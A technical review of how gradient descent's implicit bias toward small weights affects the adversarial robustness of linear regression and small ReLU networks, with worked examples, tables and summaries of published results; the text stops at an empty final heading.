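# Implicit regularisation from gradient training and adversarial robustness: evidence from linear regression and ReLU networks

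## What implicit regularisation and adversarial robustness mean

Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. This tendency comes from the steps the algorithm takes, not from a term in the training objective. Many papers call it "implicit bias". Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy when an attacker makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Researchers first studied implicit regularisation to explain why models with far more parameters than training examples still predict well on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys that research and names vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one of its wider implications.

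Whether implicit regularisation makes a model harder or easier to fool depends on the attack, the noise in the data and the kind of model. For linear regression with unlimited data, *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) proves that gradient descent, stopped at the right moment, comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness to input changes of a given Euclidean length. It can fall arbitrarily far short when the size of the change is measured in other ways. Noise matters because it inflates the weights. In the least-squares fit analysed in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022), noise in the outputs adds a term proportional to its variance to the expected squared length of the weight vector. For small neural networks, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022)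 shows that gradient training can end at a fragile solution even when there is a robust network that classifies the same data correctly.

### Models, losses and gradient training

A linear model takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers or "features", multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

A two-layer ReLU network puts a layer of k "neurons" between input and output:

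f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_k max(0, w_k·x + b_k).

Here each w_j is a vector of weights. Each neuron computes a linear function of the input, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces the result with zero when it is negative. The network's output is a weighted sum of these values. The network behaves like a linear model as long as the same neurons stay above zero, but its slope changes when a change in the input switches a neuron on or off.

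Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The squared loss, (y − f(x))², suits tasks where the right answer y is itself a number. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), suits tasks with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The predicted class is then the sign of the output f(x), and the loss shrinks as the output moves further in the direction of the correct label.

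Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, computes the gradient of the total loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), takes a step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow a smooth path. Many theorems concern gradient flow because, as Vardi notes, it is often easier to analyse.

Each training example gives one equation for the weights of a linear model. With more weights than examples, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so if one exact solution exists, there are infinitely many. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, use a dataset with a single example, x = (1, 2) and y = 1. An exact fit needs w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and every point on that line fits, such as (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (3, −1). Solutions that fit every training example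 exactly, and so have zero loss, are called interpolating solutions. These three make different predictions on the new input (1, 0), giving 1, 0 and 3 respectively.

The data do not determine which of them to choose. Explicit regularisation makes the choice by adding a penalty to the loss. In ridge regression, for instance, the penalty is a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector. Gradient descent makes a choice even without a penalty. If it starts from zero weights, it ends at (0.2, 0.4), the point on the line nearest to the origin.

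### Attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input that changes the predicted class or, where the output is a number, raises the error. Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The vector (3, −4) has ℓ1 norm 7, ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4. For a given norm and radius r, the attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

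The choice of norm matters a lot when there are many features. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.1 can shift every feature by 0.1 at once. With 10,000 features, this change has an ℓ2 norm of 10 and an ℓ1 norm of 1,000.

Whether a radius is small also depends on the size of the inputs. If each of d features is of size about 1, the input has length about √d, so Vardi and colleagues place their training inputs on a sphere of radius √d. Any two such inputs are at most 2√d apart, so an attacker who can make changes of that order can turn an input of one class into an input of the other. A classifier in this setting can therefore at best be √d-robust, meaning that no change much smaller than √d flips its prediction.

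Suppose a linear model has weights w = (3, −4). Adding δ to the input changes the output by w·δ = 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. The most an attacker can raise the output depends on the norm used to limit δ. Take a radius of 1 in each case. An ℓ∞ attacker raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 1, which raises the output by 7. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving along the weight vector, with δ = (0.6, −0.8), and raises the output by 5. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight. Lowering the second feature by 1 raises the output by 4.

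Those gains are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the weights. The general notion is the dual norm, which for a given attack norm is the largest output change that an attack of size 1 can cause:

‖w‖∗ = the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, so the ℓ1 norm of the weights controls how much an ℓ∞ attack can change the prediction, and the ℓ∞ norm of the weights does the same for an ℓ1 attack.

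### The worst-case error of a linear model

The dual norm leads directly to a formula for the damage an attacker can do. Write e = y − w·x for the error before the attack. After it, the error is e − w·δ. As δ runs over all the changes the attacker may make, w·δ takes every value from −r‖w‖∗ to r‖w‖∗. If e is positive, the attacker chooses the lower end and pushes the error up to e + r‖w‖∗. If e is negative, the upper end pushes it down to e − r‖w‖∗. Either way the size of the error becomes |e| + r‖w‖∗, and so

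max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|y − w·x| + r‖w‖∗)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) states this for any attack norm. Ribeiro and Schön prove it for the ℓp family and construct the worst perturbation in each case. For ℓ∞, this perturbation moves every feature by the full radius in the direction of the sign of its weight. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks, is based on the same construction and treats the network as linear near the input.

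A linear model with weights w = (3, −4) outputs 7 for the input x = (1, −1). If the target is y = 6, its squared error is 1. At radius 0.1, an ℓ∞ attack raises the error to (1 + 0.7)² = 2.89, an ℓ2 attack to 2.25 and an ℓ1 attack to 1.96.

The first part of the formula is the ordinary error, and the second is the attack radius times the size of the weights. The input x appears only in the first part, so the attacker can shift the output by the same amount at every point. A linear model's sensitivity to attack is therefore the size of its weights, measured in the norm dual to the one used for the attack. This is why a preference for small weights is relevant to robustness.

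It also shows why the attack norm matters. The table gives the largest output change per unit of attack radius for five exact fits of the one-example dataset above, x = (1, 2) and y = 1.

| Weights | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 4.00 | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

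All five have zero training error, but under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1 the squared error at the training point is 0.1 for (3, −1) and 0.002 for (0.2, 0.4). Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4), and no exact fit has a lower error under ℓ2 attacks. However, (0, 0.5) does better against ℓ∞ attacks, and (1/3, 1/3) does better against ℓ1 attacks.

In a ReLU network, the effect of a very small attack depends on the combined slope of the neurons that are active at the input, and this slope varies from one input to another. The size of the parameters does not determine it. Two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases, and outgoing weights of 100 and −100, cancel exactly, so they can have large weights without making the output sensitive to the input. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also changes the length of the parameter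 vector but leaves the function the same.

### Fitting numbers and fitting signs

The theory covers both regression, where the model must match numbers, and classification, where it must match signs. Gradient training ends differently in the two cases, which Gunasekar and colleagues attribute to the loss. The squared loss reaches its minimum at a finite output, while the logistic loss only approaches zero as the output grows without limit.

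Suppose a model has a single weight w, its only training example is x = 1 with y = 1, and gradient flow starts from w = 0. With the squared loss, the weight follows w(t) = 1 − e^(−2t), which converges to 1. With the logistic loss, the weight grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^w). This rate shrinks but never reaches zero, so the weight keeps growing, roughly as log t.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the general version for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They assume the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training point correctly. With the logistic loss and a small enough step size, the length of the weight vector goes to infinity while its direction converges to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. After t steps, the loss has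 fallen in proportion to 1/t, but for almost every dataset the distance from the final direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it.

Weights that grow forever might seem to imply a classifier that gets ever more fragile. They do not, because doubling w doubles the output along with the attacker's effect on it. The classification version of the worst-case formula, which Ribeiro and colleagues also give, replaces the quantity y(w·x) inside the loss with y(w·x) − r‖w‖∗. The prediction flips once this reaches zero. For a correctly classified input the distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes is therefore

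y(w·x) / ‖w‖∗,

and at a training input this distance is the input-space margin. With w = (3, −4), x = (1, −1) and y = +1, the distance is 1 for an ℓ∞ attack, 1.4 for an ℓ2 attack and 1.75 for an ℓ1 attack. Multiplying the weights by any positive number leaves all of these as they are.

Fixing the scale of the outputs makes the norm of the weights informative about robustness again. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) revisit the result from robust optimisation that, among linear classifiers with y(w·x) of at least 1 on every training example, the one with the smallest dual norm tolerates the largest attack.

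Scaling all the parameters of a two-layer ReLU network also leaves its predictions unchanged. For example, doubling every parameter multiplies the output by four but does not change its sign. The theorems on such networks therefore describe the direction of the parameter vector. However, they measure the margin relative to the size of the parameters, and this margin need not match the distance an attacker must move an input to change the prediction.

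### Training points, new points and poisoned data

Results about robustness also differ in the inputs they cover. Ribeiro and Schön study the adversarial risk, which is the expected loss on a new test point, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, after the attacker makes the worst change allowed. Faghri and colleagues and Vardi and colleagues define robustness at the training inputs, and a guarantee there does not automatically extend to new data. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) reports that linear models with more parameters than examples can overfit with respect to the adversarial risk even when the training data have no noise.

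For linear regression the worst-case formula connects the adversarial risk to two familiar quantities. Let R be the ordinary risk, the expected squared error on a new point without an attacker. Ribeiro and Schön average the formula over new points and find that the adversarial risk always lies between one and two times

R + r²‖w‖∗².

A model can thus do badly under attack only if it predicts badly or its weights are large. When the inputs are Gaussian and the error is the distance from the noiseless answer, Scetbon and Dohmatob give an exact expression, which adds the cross term 2√(2/π) · r · √R · ‖w‖∗ to the same sum. Here √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable.

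In all of this work, the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model at test time. Data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training set, is a separate problem, as is the statistical problem of handling outliers. Zhao (2026) covers poisoning and robust statistics in their own section of *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. "Robust regression" often refers to methods that withstand outliers, but Ribeiro and colleagues use it for regression that minimises the worst-case error over bounded disturbances of the training inputs. They show that when the bound applies to each example separately, this regression has the same solutions as adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst-case changed version of each example. In adversarial training, the person training the model, not an attacker, changes the training inputs to prepare the model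 for attacks at test time.

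## Linear regression: why gradient descent finds small weights, and how that limits attacks

The dual norm of the weights determines how far an attacker can move a linear model's output, so the robustness of an exact fit depends on which exact fit training reaches. For the squared loss, gradient descent from zero weights converges to the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, credit this result to a 1996 book on inverse problems by Engl, Hanke and Neubauer.

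### Why the updates lead to the smallest exact fit

Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, x_n with targets y₁, …, y_n. There are more features than examples, and no input is a weighted sum of the others. Write e_i = y_i − w·x_i for the error on example i, and let the total loss be e₁² + … + e_n². A gradient step of size η changes the weights to

w + 2η(e₁x₁ + … + e_n x_n).

Whatever the errors are, each gradient descent step changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is the span of the inputs. It contains the zero vector, and the sum of any two vectors in the span is also in the span. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the span at every step.

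If the step size η is small enough, the errors shrink to zero. Let K be the n × n matrix of dot products x_i·x_j. One step turns the vector of errors e into e − 2ηKe. All eigenvalues of K are positive because no input is a weighted sum of the others. When η is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, every step reduces the length of e by at least a fixed factor. The weights then converge to an exact fit in the span.

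There is only one exact fit in the span. If u and w are both such fits, their difference u − w also lies in the span, and (u − w)·x_i = y_i − y_i = 0 for every i. So u − w is orthogonal to every input, and therefore to every weighted sum of inputs. Since u − w is itself such a sum, it is orthogonal to itself, so its length is zero and u = w.

This fit is also the shortest. Let w be the exact fit in the span and u any other exact fit. As before, u − w is orthogonal to every input, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras,

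‖u‖₂² = ‖w‖₂² + ‖u − w‖₂²,

so u is longer than w. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, the solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Training on one example at a time leads to the same place, provided it converges to an exact fit, because each of its updates is a multiple of one input.

If the only training point is x = (3, 4), with target y = 5, the span is the line through the origin and (3, 4). With η = 0.01, the first step moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), where the output is 2.5. The second moves them to (0.45, 0.6), where the output is 3.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (0.6, 0.8), which has ℓ2 norm 1.

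### What a different starting point leaves behind

If the same training starts from (4, −3) instead, the initial output is again zero, because this vector is orthogonal to (3, 4), and the initial error is again 5. The updates are therefore identical to those from the zero start and add up to (0.6, 0.8). Training ends at (4.6, −2.2), which fits the training point exactly but has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.1.

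Any starting vector splits into a part in the span of the inputs and a part b orthogonal to that span. Gradient descent replaces the first part with the minimum-norm solution w and leaves b unchanged, so the final weights have squared length ‖w‖₂² + ‖b‖₂². As Lai and colleagues state in a lemma, these weights are the exact fit nearest to the starting vector. The training error does not depend on b, because b contributes nothing to the output on any training input.

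Small random starting weights can matter when there are many features. With 10,000 features, 100 examples and independent starting weights of standard deviation 0.01, the expected squared length of b is 0.0001 × 9,900, or about 1. If the starting weights are Gaussian, the ℓ1 norm of b is close to 80, so an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 0.01 could shift the output by about 0.8 through b alone.

The table gives the squared error at the training point (3, 4) after the worst attack of radius 0.1, for three exact fits.

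| Weights | How to reach them | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0.0100 | 0.0196 |
| (4.6, −2.2) | gradient descent from (4, −3) | 0.2600 | 0.4624 |
| (0, 1.25) | smallest ℓ1 norm | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |

The zero start again gives the exact fit that best resists ℓ2 attacks, but (0, 1.25) resists ℓ∞ attacks better.

With two features the difference is small, but it can grow with the number of features. Suppose the only training input has a first feature of 100 and 10,000 further features equal to 1. The minimum-ℓ2-norm solution gives each feature a weight proportional to its value, and its ℓ1 norm is 0.505 times the target. An exact fit that uses only the first feature has an ℓ1 norm of 0.01 times the target. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore move the minimum-norm model's output about 50 times as far as the other model's, which makes the squared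 error about 2,500 times as large.

### Adversarial training reaches the same solution at small radii

Adversarial training in linear regression minimises the average over the training examples of (|e_i| + r‖w‖∗)². For an exact fit every e_i is zero and the average is r²‖w‖∗², so the best exact fit is the one with the smallest dual norm. An exact fit is not obviously the best choice overall, because a model with some error on the training points can have smaller weights, which reduces the r‖w‖∗ term for every example.

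Ribeiro and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that below a certain radius this trade never helps. The threshold depends on one number α_i per training example. Together these numbers maximise α₁y₁ + … + α_n y_n under the condition that the vector α₁x₁ + … + α_n x_n has size at most 1 in the attack norm. The threshold radius is

r̄ = 1 / (n · max |α_i|).

The interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial training loss exactly when 0 < r ≤ r̄.

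The threshold comes from the fact that the maximum of α₁y₁ + … + α_n y_n equals the smallest dual norm of any exact fit. At the maximum, each α_i is the rate at which this norm changes with the target y_i. If the model misses target i by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the norm, the error on that example rises by ε. The dual norm of the weights falls by at most |α_i|ε, which lowers the attack term by at most r|α_i|ε on each of the n examples. The total reduction, at most n·r·|α_i|·ε, can exceed the added error only if r is greater than 1/(n|α_i|). If r is below this level for every example, no combination of misses, small or large, lowers the loss.

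The original proof expresses the same balance with subgradients, which generalise slopes to functions with kinks. The absolute error |e_i| has a kink at zero, where its slope can take any value from −1 to 1. Ribeiro and colleagues show that these slopes can cancel the pull towards smaller weights if n·r·|α_i| is at most 1 for every example. Because the loss is convex, a point where the slopes cancel that pull is a global minimum.

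For the training point (3, 4) with target 5, the condition for ℓ2 attacks limits α to 1/5, and the threshold radius is 5, the length of the input. For ℓ∞ attacks, the limit is 1/4 and the threshold is 4. Below these thresholds, ℓ2-adversarial training returns the weights (0.6, 0.8), as does ordinary gradient descent from zero, while ℓ∞-adversarial training returns (0, 1.25).

The same example shows how abruptly the solution changes at the threshold. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, an earlier paper that proved that a threshold exists, use the case of one data point to explain this. The best weights for an ℓ2 attack lie along the input, so write them as a·(0.6, 0.8). For a between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is

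5(1 − a) + ra = 5 + (r − 5)a.

This is a straight line in a. If r is below 5, it slopes down and the minimum is at a = 1, the exact fit. If r is above 5, it slopes up and the minimum is at a = 0, where all the weights are zero.

With several examples, there can be a range of radii at which the solution is neither the exact fit nor zero weights. For example, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), targets 3 and 4, and an ℓ2 attack, the smallest exact fit is (3, 4, 0). Here α = (0.6, 0.8), so the threshold is 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625. Just above it, the model begins to miss the second target while still fitting the first. Ribeiro and colleagues also give the radius at and above which zero weights are optimal, ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, with the numerator measured in the attack norm. It is 5/7, or about 0.714, in this example.

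For ℓ2 attacks, the theorem implies that gradient descent from zero is equivalent to adversarial training at every radius below r̄. Ordinary training from zero therefore already minimises the worst-case error on the training set at these radii, and adversarial training adds no robustness. Adversarial training can still correct a poor initialisation, because its loss depends on the part of the weights that ordinary training never changes.

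### From the training set to new inputs

For new data, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the difference between the square root of the adversarial risk and the square root of the ordinary risk. For a minimum-norm interpolating solution and a test radius r_test, measured in the matching attack norm, the difference is at most

(r_test / r̄) · √(adversarial training loss at radius r̄).

The bound uses only quantities that a user can compute from the training data. For an interpolating solution, the adversarial training loss at this radius is r̄²‖w‖∗², so r̄ cancels and the bound becomes r_test‖w‖∗. A large threshold therefore gives no protection beyond that of small weights, although the original form of the bound suggests that it would.

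If the model has the smallest ℓ2 norm but the attacker uses the ℓ∞ norm, the corresponding bound has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of features. The factor comes from ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d‖w‖₂, which is an equality when all the weights have the same absolute value. Ribeiro and colleagues use this factor to explain earlier examples in which added features made minimum-ℓ2-norm models easier to attack. In those examples, the ℓ2 norm of the weights fell, but their ℓ1 norm did not become small enough.

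### Comparison with ridge regression and the lasso

Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² to the mean squared error, and the lasso adds λ‖w‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When there are more features than examples, ridge regression approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, but only in the limit as λ goes to zero. The lasso can have several solutions in this setting, and the one that the standard LARS algorithm computes approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm in the same limit.

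Ridge regression leaves some training error at any positive λ. For the point (3, 4) with target 5, it returns 25/(25 + λ) times the weights (0.6, 0.8), so even a tiny penalty shortens them a little. This happens because a small miss ε adds only ε² to the squared error but reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to ε. In adversarial training, the loss (|e| + r‖w‖∗)² contains the cross term 2r|e|‖w‖∗, so a small miss also adds an amount proportional to ε, and training can keep an exact fit at a positive radius.

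The methods behave more alike when there are more examples than features. Ribeiro and colleagues compared them on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements per patient to predict a disease progression score. They tracked the ten weights as they varied the penalty or radius. The weights from ℓ∞-adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso, and many were exactly zero at larger radii. The weights from ℓ2-adversarial training resembled those of ridge regression, except that they all became zero at a finite radius, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero.

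A further result explains most of this similarity. If the features have mean zero over the training set, the targets are positive and the weights are small enough, adversarial training has the same solution as minimising

mean squared error + (r‖w‖∗ + average of |y_i|)².

For ℓ∞ attacks this is the lasso with some value of λ, although no explicit formula converts r into λ. The same reasoning connects ℓ2 attacks to ridge regression. On the diabetes data, the weights stayed similar even at radii where the conditions fail.

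To guarantee a small prediction error when targets are noisy, the lasso needs a penalty proportional to the noise level, which a user rarely knows. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for ℓ∞-adversarial training, but the radius it requires does not depend on the noise level. With Gaussian noise and enough data, this radius exceeds r̄, so the guarantee applies to models that do not fit the noisy targets exactly.

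### Experiments on the threshold

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the theorem in five settings, three with synthetic data and two with real data. In the simplest, they drew 60 training examples with 200 independent Gaussian features and trained models over a range of radii and penalties. The training error of ridge regression and the lasso fell gradually as the penalty shrank. Under adversarial training, the error dropped suddenly to zero, up to numerical precision, at the radius that the formula for r̄ predicts. They found the same agreement in the other settings, which included random nonlinear features of the diabetes data and genetic data from wheat.

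In the 2022 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used the wheat data to compare how accurately the methods predict a measured trait from genetic markers. They trained on half of the 504 wheat lines, with between 1,000 and 16,000 markers. With 1,000 markers, the lasso and ℓ∞-adversarial training, each at its best penalty or radius, predicted clearly better than the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution. As the number of markers grew, the three became about equally accurate. The minimum-ℓ2-norm solution predicted better than the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution at 1,000 markers, but worse when there were many more markers. These comparisons measure test error without an attacker, so they do not rank the methods by robustness.

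The 2023 experiments also measured test error under attack. The training radius that gave the lowest error was not always the radius of the test attack. This is compatible with the theorem, which identifies the minimum of the training loss. On new data, the ordinary risk also changes with the training radius, so the best radius depends on both that risk and the effect of the attack.

### How much of the result survives a ReLU

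The derivation for linear models relies on every example contributing to every update until the model fits it. A ReLU neuron breaks this condition because its output is zero when w·x is negative, and the example then has no effect on the neuron's next update. The set of examples that affect the neuron can therefore change during training, and the final solution depends on the order in which examples stop contributing.

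Lai and colleagues study this for regression with the squared loss. Their networks have no biases, the output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, and gradient descent trains only the incoming weights. Vardi and Shamir had shown in 2021, with three data points in three dimensions, that even a single ReLU neuron need not follow a minimum-norm rule. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion had shown in 2022 that small two-layer ReLU networks reach the minimum-norm solution when the training inputs are exactly orthogonal. Lai and colleagues consider an intermediate case, random inputs with far more features than examples. These inputs are nearly orthogonal, so an update on one example barely changes the output on the others.

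A neuron with output weight +1 can produce only positive outputs or zero. Its starting weights lie in the span of the inputs and give a small positive output on every training example, so every example contributes to the first training step. This step raises the outputs on examples with positive targets. On examples with negative targets, it pushes w·x below zero, and the theorem shows that it stays there with high probability. From then on, training is ordinary linear regression on the examples with positive targets. It ends at the exact fit nearest to the weights after the first step.

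The result is not exactly the minimum-norm solution because, as in linear regression, it depends on the starting point. The first step moved the weights away from the negative examples, mostly in directions outside the span of the positive inputs. Later updates cannot remove the part outside this span, just as they could not remove (4, −3) in the linear example. For features with variance 1, the distance from the minimum-norm solution is of the order of √(n₋/d) times the typical size of a target, where n₋ is the number of negative targets. If all targets are positive, the distance is zero and the neuron ends at the same weights as linear regression from zero.

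As features are added, the distance and the length of the minimum-norm solution both go to zero. With nearly orthogonal inputs, this length is of the order of √(n₊/d) times the typical target, where n₊ is the number of positive targets. If positive and negative targets are equally common, the distance shrinks at the same rate. The length of the neuron's weights is then within a constant factor of the smallest possible length, but the ratio of the two need not approach 1.

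A pair of neurons with output weights +1 and −1 can fit targets of both signs. The first neuron learns the positive examples and the second learns the negative ones, and each ends at a similar distance from its part of the minimum-norm solution. This distance cannot be zero for both neurons, because the data contain positive targets, negative targets or both.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. When features have equal variance, their number must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. In simulations with 10 examples and 2,000 features, training behaved as the theorem predicts when the initial outputs were positive on every example. From a random start, at least one positive example stayed inactive throughout, and training stopped without fitting all the data. With 15 features, the examples did not separate cleanly into active and inactive ones, even when the initial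 outputs were all positive.

Lai and colleagues prove which solution training reaches, but they do not study attacks or adversarial risk. Small weights still limit an attacker. An ℓ2 attack of radius r can change a single neuron's output by at most r‖w‖₂, because the ReLU never enlarges a change in w·x. For the pair, the limit is r times the sum of the two weight lengths.

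## Linear regression: when noise, extra features and exact fitting weaken robustness

Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, but that norm can still be large. When the targets contain noise, an exact fit has to reproduce the noise as well as the underlying pattern. This requires larger weights, which increase the dual norm and so make the model more sensitive to attack.

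### How fitting noise adds weight

Suppose the targets follow y_i = θ·x_i + ε_i, where θ is the vector of true weights and the ε_i are independent noise terms with mean zero and variance σ². The minimum-norm solution is the sum of two vectors, the weights that clean targets would give and the weights that fit the noise. The clean part is the projection of θ onto the span of the inputs, so it is never longer than θ. The noise part has no such limit. Ribeiro and Schön derive the expected squared length of the whole solution. Written with the eigenvalues k₁, …, k_n of K, the matrix of dot products between training inputs, it is

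‖projection of θ‖₂² + σ²(1/k₁ + … + 1/k_n).

K has a small eigenvalue when some training inputs are nearly the same. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) and the true weights are (1, 0, 0), so both clean targets are 1. If noise raises the second target to 1.1, the smallest exact fit becomes (1, 1, 0). The inputs differ by 0.1 in the second coordinate, so that coordinate needs a weight of 1 to fit the 0.1 difference between the targets. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 on both targets, the expected squared length of the fitted weights rises from 1 to 3.01.

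Ridge regression, with its penalty λ‖w‖₂², is the natural comparison because it still favours small weights but doesn't require an exact fit. It replaces each 1/k_i in the noise term with k_i/(k_i + nλ)², which is close to zero when k_i is much smaller than nλ. In the example, setting λ = 0.05 reduces the noise's contribution to the expected squared length from 2.01 to 0.009, but it also introduces a small error in the clean part, which changes from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.95, 0.05, 0).

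### Extra features and ℓ2 attacks

The noise term depends strongly on the number of features. Ribeiro and Schön use formulas from a 2019 paper by Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani for uncorrelated features with variance 1. Let γ = d/n be the number of features per training example. As d and n grow together, the expected squared length of the weights approaches

‖θ‖₂² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and ‖θ‖₂²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

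The noise term is largest near γ = 1, where the model has just enough weights to fit every target. Adding more features gives the model more ways to fit the same noise, so the smallest weight vector that fits it gets smaller.

The table gives the values of the formulas for ‖θ‖₂² = 2, σ² = 1 and an ℓ2 attack of radius 2. The last column is the ordinary risk plus r²‖w‖₂², which is at least half the adversarial risk.

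| Features per example | Ordinary risk | Squared length of weights | Lower bound on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 14.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 54.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.18 | 11.82 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.31 | 4.2 |

Ribeiro and Schön show that double descent, a pattern known from ordinary risk, also occurs in ℓ2-adversarial risk. Both risks peak where the number of features equals the number of examples, then fall again as more features are added. Ribeiro and Schön's simulations with 300 training examples closely follow the predicted bounds.

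Part of the gain in robustness comes from learning less of the true weights. Their Euclidean norm stays fixed as the number of features grows, so the span of the inputs captures a smaller and smaller share of them. A model that always outputs zero has a risk of 3 in this setting, with or without an attack. At ten features per example, the minimum-norm solution has only slightly lower risk than that model without an attack, and higher risk under attack.

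### Why ℓ∞ attacks behave differently

The effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which extra features do not reduce as they do the ℓ2 norm. Suppose the targets are clean, θ has length 1 and the input distribution looks the same from every direction. The ℓ2 norm of the minimum-norm solution is then close to √(n/d). In simulations, Ribeiro and Schön found that the solution's ℓ1 norm stays near 0.8√n, however many features there are. They state this as a conjecture because they prove only that the ℓ1 norm stays close to its mean. With 100 examples, going from 1,000 to 10,000 features lowers the ℓ2 norm from about 0.32 to 0.10 but leaves the ℓ1 norm at about 8.

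The difference arises because the solution spreads its weight over all the features. With ten times as many features, each weight is about a tenth as large, so the sum of the absolute values stays about the same while the sum of the squares falls to about a tenth.

These figures are for a fixed attack radius and features with variance 1. A typical input gets longer as d grows, so the attack gets smaller relative to it. Ribeiro and Schön consider two corrections. Dividing every feature by √d keeps the Euclidean length of a typical input constant, and dividing by √(log d) keeps its largest entry roughly constant. The model then needs larger weights to make the same predictions, which has the same effect as a larger attack radius. The table shows how the largest output change an attacker can cause depends on d for a fixed number of examples.

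| Scaling of the features | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | shrinks as 1/√d | stays level |
| Divided by √(log d) | shrinks as √(log d/d) | grows as √(log d) |
| Divided by √d | levels off | grows as √d |

The ℓ∞ column depends on the conjecture, and simulations with 100 examples are consistent with it. When features shrink by √d, the squared ℓ2 norm levels off near n(‖θ‖₂² + σ²). More training data then makes the model easier to attack, even in the ℓ2 norm.

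Growth is fastest when an ℓ∞ attack has a radius proportional to the Euclidean length of the input. Suppose the radius is 1% of that length. An input with 10,000 features of size 1 has length 100, so the attacker can change every feature by 1, which is its full size. Ribeiro and Schön point out that well-known examples of brittleness in high dimensions contain this mismatch between norms, often implicitly.

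They also test whether the problem remains when extra features are useful. In this test, 20 hidden variables determine the target, apart from a little noise, and each feature is a noisy mixture of them. Adding features therefore makes the hidden variables easier to estimate, and the ordinary risk keeps falling. With 200 examples and features scaled by √d, the ℓ2-adversarial risk also falls, but the ℓ∞-adversarial risk grows in proportion to d. Under √(log d) scaling, the ℓ∞-adversarial risk stays roughly level.

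Ridge regression does not prevent this growth. In experiments with 100 examples and √d scaling, the ℓ1 norm of the ridge solution kept growing with d at every penalty tested. The lasso and ℓ∞-adversarial training both stopped the growth, because they penalise the ℓ1 norm directly.

### Exact fits to clean data

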